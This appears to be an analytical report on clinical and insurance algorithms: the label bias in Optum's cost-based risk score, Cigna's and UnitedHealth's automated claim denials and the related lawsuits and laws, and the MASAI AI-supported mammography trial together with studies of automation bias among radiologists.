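Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in medical costs than White patients. Less of the spending on them went to inpatient surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or face discrimination from them. The study did not measure how much each factor contributed to the gap.

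Suppose patients A and B each have four chronic conditions. A sees specialists regularly and has medical bills of $10,000 a year. B struggles to get to a clinic and has bills of $8,200. A model that forecasts both bills perfectly gives B the lower score. To match A's score, B would have to become sick enough to add $1,800 to the yearly bills. Similarly, across thousands of patients, if one group gets less care than another at the same level of illness, its members will be sicker at the same score. Forecasting spending more accurately doesn't fix this, because B's bills really are lower.

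Leaving out race did not prevent this. The inputs included the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, and a patient who used little care last year will often use little next year. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Obermeyer later co-wrote, says that a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased "regardless" of its input variables, so developers should concentrate on what the model predicts (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021).

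### What the doctors' review changed

Doctors helped decide which patients enrolled in the program. The hospital referred patients with risk scores above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from health records and insurance claims and considered whether each patient would benefit. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Enrollment also depended on administrative factors, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home.

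Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of the doctors' judgement by simulating other ways of choosing patients, while keeping the actual number of enrolments at each score level. If patients at each level had been chosen at random, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with 19.2% in the real programme. If the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level had been chosen, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors' judgement therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between random selection and selection by predicted illness (0.9 of 8.6 percentage points), and even that difference could be due to chance (reported P = 0.83).

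These doctors were competent to assess illness and had the authority to act on their assessments, but they could not see patterns across patients. A doctor might open the file of a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a score at the 97th percentile. Nothing in that file is wrong, since the score is a fair forecast of the patient's costs and some White patients with the same score also have five conditions. The error exists only as a difference between averages, so a doctor cannot find it in a single file, however carefully they read it. Finding it requires sorting thousands of patients by score and comparing their health by race.

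The doctors also never saw some of the patients the error affected, because the hospital did not refer sick patients whose low spending kept them below the 55th percentile.

Doctors could still have reduced the disparity without detecting the error, by favouring the sickest patients at any given score. The 26.9% simulation suggests that the records held enough information to identify those patients. But a doctor may instead take a lower score as a sign of better health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* raises the possibility that clinicians did not know a low score could result from past undertreatment.

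Another programme, a Medicare primary care scheme, required that clinicians be able to adjust patients' risk scores using their own judgement. Morgan, Chivers and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians were slightly less likely to review the scores of their Black patients, which suggests that a review step can itself add a disparity.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

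| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The models differed by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they found, but the Black share nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have had little warning of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that changing the label produced the full rise to 46.5%, but that figure comes from the simulated swaps. With the retrained model, the Black share reached 26.7%.

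The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

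*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found a similar bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey to predict high spending. The label problem was therefore probably not peculiar to one hospital, although the finding about doctors' judgement still comes from a single hospital.

The 84% improvement was measured on stored data, not in a live programme. In 2019 the researchers still hoped to bring the change into a later version of the product. The new label also depends partly on access to care, because a record lists a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it.

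### The manufacturer's reply and the case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. In a statement that Massive Science published, Optum blamed one health system's "incorrect use" of the tool, which it said was not meant to help doctors make decisions about care. But in the *Nature* story, Optum pointed to the doctor's expertise as a safeguard. Based on the enrolment figures, this safeguard seems to have done little.

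Obermeyer agreed that the score was an unbiased forecast of cost, but disagreed that one hospital had misused it. He told the reporter that everyone knew what the score predicted and that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". The study supports his claim that the practice was common, since companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies all used similar cost models. The size of the bias may vary between models, however. Milliman, a competing vendor, tested two of its own models on Medicare patients in 2020 and found no sign of racial bias by the *Science* study's definition.

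The purchaser may also have cared about cost itself. A health system that pays for its patients' care has reason to look for the most expensive patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money. But they note that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a purchaser interested only in savings should therefore prefer to predict avoidable costs. The model trained to do so found more of those costs than the total-cost model did, and it selected about 50% more Black patients.

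The objection applies more strongly to the chronic-conditions label, which identifies fewer of the expensive patients. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is the information that doctors and accountants would both find most useful.

### Cost-based scores since 2019

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems still use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management. It puts the reach of such tools at about 200 million Americans a year, but that estimate dates from 2019 and does not show how many of today's tools predict cost.

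Developers continue to build cost models. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* presents Franklin, which predicts Medicare patients' costs more accurately than an established formula. Franklin places 15.8% of Black patients in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted costs, close to the 16.0% whose actual costs were that low. The older formula places 10.1% there. Cost is a sensible target for adjusting payments to insurers, but if a hospital used the same forecast to allocate extra care, the more accurate model would put more Black patients at the bottom of the priority list.

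Other researchers have used the 2019 case to develop ways of catching a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a measure of how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Racial differences remained among lower-risk patients. A developer could run this comparison before choosing a label.

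*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds that when cost is the only recorded outcome, leaving out some predictors can make a model both fairer and better at finding ill patients. A simpler model is less able to identify people whose care is expensive but who are not especially sick.

Modenesi and colleagues converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness and re-examined it using a synthetic dataset that the 2019 team had released. They detected no error on average, but the score underestimated illness for the sickest third of the records and overestimated it for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. The disparity therefore came partly from an error that affected all very sick patients and partly from a difference between Black and White patients who were otherwise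 similar.

### The US rule on decision tools

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score broke no regulator's rules in 2019. New York's insurance and health regulators still wrote to UnitedHealth that October, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act followed in May 2024. It bars hospitals, other providers and health insurers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). These include risk prediction tools (Fierce Healthcare, *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*). The rule also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce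 the risk of discrimination from each one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

This duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the fault in Optum's score was in its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. The duty would probably have covered the score anyway, because the score used age and sex. But a hospital could examine how a tool uses those inputs without asking what the tool predicts. A hospital would not have to identify a cost model that used none of the listed inputs, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

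A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by race, age and disability. In July, HHS ended liability for *disparate impact* under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means discriminatory effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Statistical disparities now count only as possible evidence of intent.

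LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the July change applies only to Title VI. The change may also affect Section 1557, because disparate impact is a core feature of that section too, according to a commentary from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. Obermeyer and colleagues regarded the bias in the score as inadvertent, and their evidence was a statistical disparity. That would probably not be enough to prove a violation of a law that covers only intentional discrimination.

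In December 2025, HHS also proposed in *HTI-5* to drop its requirement for "model cards" for clinical decision algorithms (Pechette, 2026). A model card is a standard summary of how a model works. A hospital could learn from it which outcome a score predicts, without the rare access to data that the 2019 researchers had.

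## Insurance denials signed by doctors who had little time or freedom to disagree

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The doctors who screened patients with Optum's risk score, by contrast, could read each patient's records. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told the reporters that this doctor should examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use professional judgement.

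A lawsuit accuses a second insurer, UnitedHealth, of letting software decide when to stop paying for nursing home care, although its plan documents promised that clinicians would decide. UnitedHealth denies this.

### Cigna's list of approved diagnoses

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each one. When a bill comes in, software checks whether the list pairs the billed procedure with the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and a Cigna medical director signs the denial. The software matches entries on a list rather than using a model trained on past cases, so it has no training labels that could be wrong. Its accuracy depends on the list and on the codes in the bill.

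Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The average comes from internal Cigna spreadsheets, which tracked how many PxDx cases each medical director handled and how fast. ProPublica's article does not give the total hours recorded, but the two figures imply about 100. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, so the average does not show that a doctor looked at each claim.

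One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

Former executives said that a conventional denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to question them, until PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. An internal presentation estimated that the addition would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so on these figures the change saved money only if Cigna denied the claims without such a review.

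Checking claims by matching codes can miss the reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors need the test to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

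Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine claims with correct diagnosis codes, and that patients do not lose care, since the review comes after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheets. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and argued that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Some of the 300,000 denials were probably correct, but the published figures do not show how many, or how many claims the same system approved.

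### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so they save money when a patient spends less time in a nursing home.

The disputed software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to The Hospitalist, the lawsuit alleges that it compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients and produces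 a target discharge date.

Such an estimate describes what happened to similar patients, some of whom needed longer than others. A reviewer can recognise a patient who is recovering slowly, but naviHealth reportedly gave its staff little room to act on that. In 2022 it told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the algorithm's projected length, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. These figures come from company documents that the news site STAT obtained, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

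For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1% as an overall target, so a case manager could presumably give one patient extra days, but only by shortening other patients' stays. The target also makes the forecast hard to test, because if staff end coverage near the predicted date, the recorded stay will match the prediction whether or not the patient has recovered.

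STAT's Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria for coverage. Two days later Walter received a denial. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, so the case shows how a naviHealth doctor used a prediction but not what happened at UnitedHealthcare.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. A naviHealth spokesperson said the predictions help patients and nursing homes plan for discharge and "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. That may be the company's written policy, but if the reported targets are accurate, staff had strong reasons to treat an estimate as a limit.

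### The Senate's denial figures

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for *prior authorisation*, the insurer's agreement to pay before care begins. The initial denial rate for post-acute care, which patients receive in a facility after a hospital stay, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation, it rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the public totals would not have shown the increase.

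The evidence that nH Predict caused the rise is weak. These rates count requests to enter a facility, while the algorithm estimated how long patients would stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, although STAT reported that it played a part in them. Denials also rose for rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, and UnitedHealth has told a court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. The largest increases also came well after July 2019, when the company says it began using nH Predict, while the Senate report gives 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare.

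Other software may have contributed. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to the minutes of an internal committee, reviews became faster and denials increased, because the process uncovered evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The extra denials could therefore have been more accurate, although this is only the company's explanation.

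The same committee considered a tool that pointed clinicians to relevant passages in a patient's records. When members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. The committee also heard that the tool cut the average review by six to ten minutes, and approved it. The company was relying on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes while giving them less time per case, though the minutes saved may previously have been spent searching records rather than making judgements.

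### Why doctors rarely disagreed

State rules or an insurance contract may require a clinician's decision, but the insurer can comply on paper with a signature. Signing what the software proposes takes almost no effort. To disagree, a Cigna doctor would have had to take the claim out of the batch, open the file and find a reason to pay. At naviHealth, a stay longer than the software proposed counted against the case manager's target.

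Cigna also measured speed, sending its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and naviHealth measured agreement by comparing actual stays with predicted ones. Neither reported measure would have revealed a wrong denial, and a reviewer who approved every recommendation without reading it would have looked better on them than one who stopped to correct mistakes.

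Cigna's doctors were qualified and had the formal power to approve claims, but they lacked the time and records to judge them. NaviHealth's case managers followed individual patients and could tell who was still unwell, but they could lose their jobs for acting on that knowledge. The reported targets applied to case managers, and it is not publicly known whether the medical directors who signed the denials had similar targets.

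Patients could have supplied the missing information by appealing, but Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial, which would have led to 15,000 appeals from the 300,000 denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described the economics: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Most PxDx claims were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew many patients would rather pay than appeal.

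### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. That is about two appeals for every 1,000 denied patients, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

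KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives better figures for Medicare Advantage insurers as a group. It summarises two reports by the inspector general of the US health department. Insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their representatives appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals. For every 1,000 denials, that means 180 were appealed, 171 were reversed, and 820 went unchallenged. The error rate was therefore between 17%, if all 820 unchallenged denials were correct, and 99%, if all of them were wrong.

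The table repeats this calculation for the other figures.

| Denials | Appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| nH Predict, as alleged in the lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

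Even these ranges assume that every successful appeal exposed an error and every failed one confirmed a correct denial. KFF notes that an insurer may give in because the next stage is an independent review, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. Some appeals may succeed because they include records the first reviewer never received. Conversely, van Terheyden lost his first appeal even though an outside doctor later found the test justified.

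People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, or a relative or doctor who can help them. The error rate among unchallenged denials is therefore probably lower than among appealed ones. It could still be high, since many of these patients are old, ill and recovering from a hospital stay.

ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, drew a similar inference about Cigna from an 80% reversal rate in appeals over prior authorisation. Rodgers wrote that if Cigna's commercial plans had comparable rates, PxDx was probably making patients pay for care that their insurance should have covered. That is a good reason to investigate, but PxDx reviewed bills after treatment rather than requests before it, so its error rate could be quite different.

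A more reliable method is to have independent doctors review a sample of all denials. The inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate report. The sample covered many insurers and types of care, so the study does not give an error rate for nH Predict. The rate for post-acute care may have been higher than 13%, because it was among the areas most prone to wrongful denials.

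Appeals can still help an insurer find its mistakes. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to predict which denials were likely to be appealed. An internal email described the aim as making the correct decision early. The Senate report suggests that the company may have wanted to correct only the denials likely to be appealed. The emails are consistent with both explanations, but either way, a model trained on appeals would learn little about patients who never file one.

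### The lawsuits in late 2026

Neither lawsuit has reached trial, and the central allegations remain unproven. The case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. A federal judge later dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

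That order, from March 2026, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records on the pay and performance reviews of care coordinators, and on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It does not have to disclose the source code. UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but the court left that question for later.

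In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. These dates may have changed. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and asked both sides to propose later deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). A new scheduling order followed on 18 September, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

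The Cigna case, which patients filed in California in 2023, is at a similar stage. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna broke the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, The Hospitalist reported. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026) gave Cigna until 23 December to respond, but the plaintiffs filed about two weeks after the date it set for them, so the later deadlines may have changed too.

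### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, says that only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. If an insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software in the review, the tool must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. The wording is broad enough to cover simple matching software as well as machine-learning models.

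Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial that involves medical necessity, and to use independent judgement without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 unread denials at once would probably violate this requirement. But neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so a regulator would still need an insurer's internal records to tell a real review from a quick signature.

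Both laws also have limited reach. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth used nH Predict, and exempts most health plans that employers fund themselves.

Since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care in that setting. In February 2024, a federal memo allowed insurers to use AI to help predict the length of a stay, but required them to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate report objected that the memo did not explain how to keep predictions from influencing reviewers. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and adopt internal rules to protect reviewers' independence.

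No published figures seem to show whether doctors in California or Arizona now spend longer on denials or overrule the software more often. KFF notes that Medicare Advantage insurers do not yet have to report denials and appeals by type of service, which makes it hard to tell whether reforms are working. The government began a pilot to collect these data in 2026 and expects to require reporting in 2027, but KFF estimates that the data will not be available for several years.

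## Breast screening in Sweden: a deployment tested in a randomised trial

The public record on insurance denials has few figures on how often doctors overruled the software, or whether they were right to. MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, produced evidence on both. Radiologists declined to act on most of the software's strongest warnings, and researchers then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. With AI, radiologists found more cancers, missed no more than usual, and did far less reading.

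### From two readers to one or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. If either reader flags a mammogram, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

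Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes roughly twice the work. Breast radiologists are scarce, and most of the work is spent on healthy women, since ordinary screening in the trial found cancer in about five women per 1,000.

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, kept the second reader only for higher-risk examinations. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial program, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The program came calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.

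| Risk score | Expected share of examinations | Radiologists reading | Program marks suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | 70% | One | No |
| 8 or 9 (intermediate) | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | 10% | Two | Yes |

The program also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

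A radiologist still examined every woman's images, including those with the lowest scores. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which then received ordinary double reading.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on at the end of the reading. This design partly follows Sterz and colleagues' advice to let people form a view before they see the machine's output. The score was deliberately left visible to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring examinations have a reason to recall fewer healthy women from that group, and a score of 10 gives them a reason to look harder.

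This division of attention makes sense only if most cancers get high scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the same version of the program gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. Many of the hardest cases would therefore go to a single reader, often with a reassuring score.

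### The trial and its results

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. A computer randomly assigned the rest to AI-supported or ordinary reading after their mammograms, so neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew who was in which group.

The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, but they could not choose it. They rolled a die before each session to decide. The same pool of 16 radiologists read for both groups, so the comparison was not between enthusiasts for AI and sceptics. Eleven of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience of screening.

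The detection and workload figures below come from Hernström and colleagues. The last three rows come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
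|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and produced only seven more false positives. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings because the process dropped second readings. The 44% refers to the number of readings, not the time spent on them.

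Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to cause harm, did not increase. But radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group (31) than in the other group (40), though the difference could be due to chance.

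### How often radiologists overruled the software

The program gave its top score to 3,800 examinations in the AI group. Even if all 338 cancers had been among them, only 9% of these flags would have been correct, a lower PPV than the sepsis alerts had at Michigan. The false flags did less damage in MASAI because they only restored the second reading that every woman used to get, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts a clinician who is doing something else. However often the program was wrong, radiologists could not end up doing more readings than under the old system.

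Radiologists also dismissed many of the flags, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives. They could see the images themselves and had the authority to decide. Their judgement probably prevented many false alarms. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled nine studies of various AI systems working alone and estimated a specificity of 92.4%, which means flagging about 76 in every 1,000 healthy women. In MASAI, about 15 in 1,000 had a false positive. The comparison is rough because the systems and thresholds differed.

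A high override rate doesn't prove that the radiologists judged well, though. Some of the women they chose not to recall could have had cancer, and the count of cancers found at screening would not include those cancers.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Interval cancers fill that gap. The final report defines them as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A cancer diagnosed a year after a clear result therefore counts as an interval cancer, however the radiologist or the program assessed the mammogram. Epic's sepsis labels, by contrast, depended on whether clinicians had recognised and treated the illness.

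The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers than double reading. The researchers decided in advance to treat it as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening met this criterion, but the confidence interval includes zero difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases* nevertheless reported the 12% as a benefit of AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the reduction as non-significant.

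The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer came to light over the following two years. Chance may account for part of the mismatch. Otherwise, the remaining extra cancers would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused any trouble. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early can save a life, but finding a harmless one, which doctors call *overdiagnosis*, leads to treatment that the woman did not need.

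The same problem affects sensitivity, which was significantly higher with AI, because the calculation counts every extra cancer as a success, including any harmless ones. The small size of the invasive cancers fits earlier detection, and the lack of any increase in low-grade in situ disease is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), although the researchers present those counts as descriptive. Later screening rounds should show whether fewer advanced cancers follow.

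### The 2023 experiment with wrong suggestions

One of the best-known earlier findings about AI in mammography was much more worrying. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale that radiologists use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next.

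The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
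|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

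*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers interpreted brain scans with and without AI. The AI had falsely flagged some of the scans as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Experience may therefore protect against some kinds of false alarm, though each group was tiny.

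*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the other experiment, an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On cancers that the AI system had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they read with the AI. This result is the more troubling of the two for MASAI, because most examinations with no marks in that trial had only one reader.

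### Why both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues isolated a weakness by making the suggestions wrong in 30% of the test cases, whereas MASAI measured the combined effect of correct and incorrect output in the proportions found in real screening.

A rough calculation shows how much overall accuracy depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. If very experienced radiologists are right 82.3% of the time after a correct suggestion and 45.5% of the time after a wrong one, they classify about 71% of mammograms correctly when 30% of suggestions are wrong, and about 82% when 1% are wrong. Each wrong suggestion is just as likely to mislead them in the second case, but they see fewer of them.

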